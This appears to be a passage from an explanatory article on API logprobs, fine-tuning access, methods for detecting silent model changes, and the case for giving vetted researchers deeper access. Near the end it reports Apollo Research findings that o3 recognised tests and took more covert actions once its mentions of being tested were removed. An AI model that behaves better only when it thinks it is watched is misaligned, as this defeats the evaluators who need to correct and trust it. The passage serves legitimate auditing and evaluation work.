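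A developer who only wants a classifier to stick to its permitted labels probably loses little without logit bias. Many APIs offer structured outputs, where the customer specifies a format or a list of allowed values and the provider stops the model from producing anything else. This is often easier than using logit bias, which works on individual tokens, because a label may consist of several tokens. Structured outputs guarantee the form of an answer but not its correctness, and they don't provide a confidence score.

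A block-list would cover most word bans. Neither substitute lets a developer make a word slightly less common or make the many small adjustments needed to imitate fine-tuning.

### What prompts can't easily replace

Automat's bots more than tripled their success rate after fine-tuning, the clearest measured benefit among OpenAI's own examples. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't show how much of that improvement better prompts could have achieved.

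The usual alternative to fine-tuning is to put the examples in the prompt, which can get expensive. Suppose a company teaches a model its house style with 50 examples of 200 tokens each. Putting them in the prompt adds 10,000 tokens to every request, which costs $10,000 over a million requests at $1 per million tokens. Fine-tuning on the same examples for three passes uses 30,000 tokens, which would cost 75 cents at the $25 per million that OpenAI charged for vision fine-tuning on GPT-4o. The saving would be smaller if the provider discounted repeated prompts or charged more to run a fine-tuned model.

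Some developers say prompts don't work well enough at any price. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer who uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters reports that neither prompts nor retrieval, which adds relevant documents to the prompt, had produced a consistent personality. Retrieval mainly supplies facts, so it may be poorly suited to teaching a manner of speaking.

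In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, another developer who had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money and computing time had been wasted. A commenter had expected six months' notice before the GPT-4.1 models shut down, but OpenAI gave about three. These are individual accounts and don't show how many customers lost money.

### Calls that fail without explanation

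Some developers have had trouble getting logprobs even where OpenAI still offers them. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer who had already switched reasoning off reports that requests to GPT-5.2 worked until a few days earlier, then began to fail with a general server error.

Another user tested four models. GPT-5.1 returned five logprobs per token, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed when the user asked for more than one. With a single logprob, a developer can still see how likely the chosen label was, but can't average over other digits or scores. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 could return 20 logprobs, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Developers couldn't tell from the error message whether OpenAI had withdrawn the feature or had a fault to fix, so they didn't know whether to wait or rewrite their software.

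In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a developer asked for an official table showing which models accept which reasoning and randomness settings. Another user posted an unofficial one, in which only two of the 22 models accepted a reasoning effort of "none". OpenAI's reasoning models now require that setting to return logprobs.

### Moving to an open model

A developer who runs an open model can read every logprob, change any logit and fine-tune without asking permission. Some companies that host open models also return logprobs. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and got logprobs from 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%).

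However, more access doesn't make up for a weaker model. In Wang and colleagues' scoring test, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% accuracy with logprobs, below GPT-4o's 84.0% without them. A larger open model might match GPT-4o, but would cost more to run. A customer leaving OpenAI can reuse their training examples on an open model, but can't take the fine-tuned model with them.

### How would anyone know that a model had changed?

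A provider can change the model behind an API without telling customers. It might substitute a compressed copy to save money, or edit a hidden prompt. Suppose a change raises C's logit from 0 to 0.5 in the toy vocabulary. An API that always picks the most likely token still returns A, so the text looks the same, but A's logprob falls from −0.408 to −0.464.

Finlayson and colleagues proposed using API outputs to tell what kind of update a provider has made to a model. If the new logits fall outside the space that the old last layer allowed, the provider has changed that layer. A change in logits within that space suggests some other update, such as a new hidden prompt. This check needs many more logits than a top-20 list contains, so it became harder when OpenAI and Google limited the use of logprobs together with logit bias.

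A 2025 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only a short list of logprobs. Their program sends the letter "x" every hour, asks for one token and compares each day's average logprobs with the next day's. In tests on open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that used only text and were less accurate overall.

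Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models and none at OpenAI. No provider confirmed a change. Two said they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply to the researchers.

The method can show that a model has changed, but not whether it was originally the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes logprobs as the strongest software check for substitution, but an auditor needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison, and no outsider has one for a closed model.

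Auditors can now do nearly as well without logprobs on many models. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts whose two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness at its minimum, a tiny change to the model can break the tie and make one of the tokens disappear from the replies. This costs about $2.20 a year, or about 16 times as much as the logprob method. They found usable prompts for 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They then monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier sample for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes, one of which the provider's public changelog confirmed.

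Hidden reasoning can make this method fail too, because the auditor can't see the first token the model generates. GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs and can't run without reasoning, so neither cheap method is likely to work on it. An auditor would have to use longer tests that compare many complete answers.

### Giving the features back to vetted researchers

Providers could restore the features only for researchers they have vetted. Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* discusses giving researchers the minimum access they need through an API. OpenAI has made such exceptions before, giving Zhan's team early access to GPT-4 fine-tuning and letting Carlini's team extract the last layers of two models.

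*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that deeper access would make evaluators less likely to miss dangerous abilities. Logprobs can make measurements less noisy. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who samples 10,000 replies still has a 37% chance of missing it. If the API returned the logprob of that reply, the evaluator could see the risk directly.

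They accept that a dishonest evaluator could use logprobs to work out a model's hidden dimension. To limit such risks, they suggest measures that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does and confidentiality agreements.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for more access, including fine-tuning and whatever access a company's own evaluators get. Its main argument is that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers removed the parts of o3's reasoning that mentioned being tested, and the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. They couldn't have done this through an ordinary API. Apollo evaluates models for AI companies, so it has an interest in wider access, but the experiment supports its concern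 about tests that rely on text alone.

Existing arrangements are often much narrower:

- According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) describes an Anthropic programme that gives safety researchers $1,000 or more in API credit under its standard usage policies. The credit helps pay for repeated sampling, but it isn't deeper access.
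- Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* points out that companies choose the few researchers they authorise. A company could therefore leave out its critics.

Vetted researchers may also need exemptions from safeguards. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Model access for third parties*, one researcher writes that cyber safeguards have been a huge problem for their team's safety work, including on Claude Opus 4.8. Outsiders can't easily assess such complaints, partly because evaluators don't always disclose what access they have.

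Vetted access also can't replace public logprobs for detecting silent changes to a model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise an auditor's unusual queries and send them to the genuine model. A special account for auditors would make this even easier, so an auditor needs an ordinary account to check what customers are getting.
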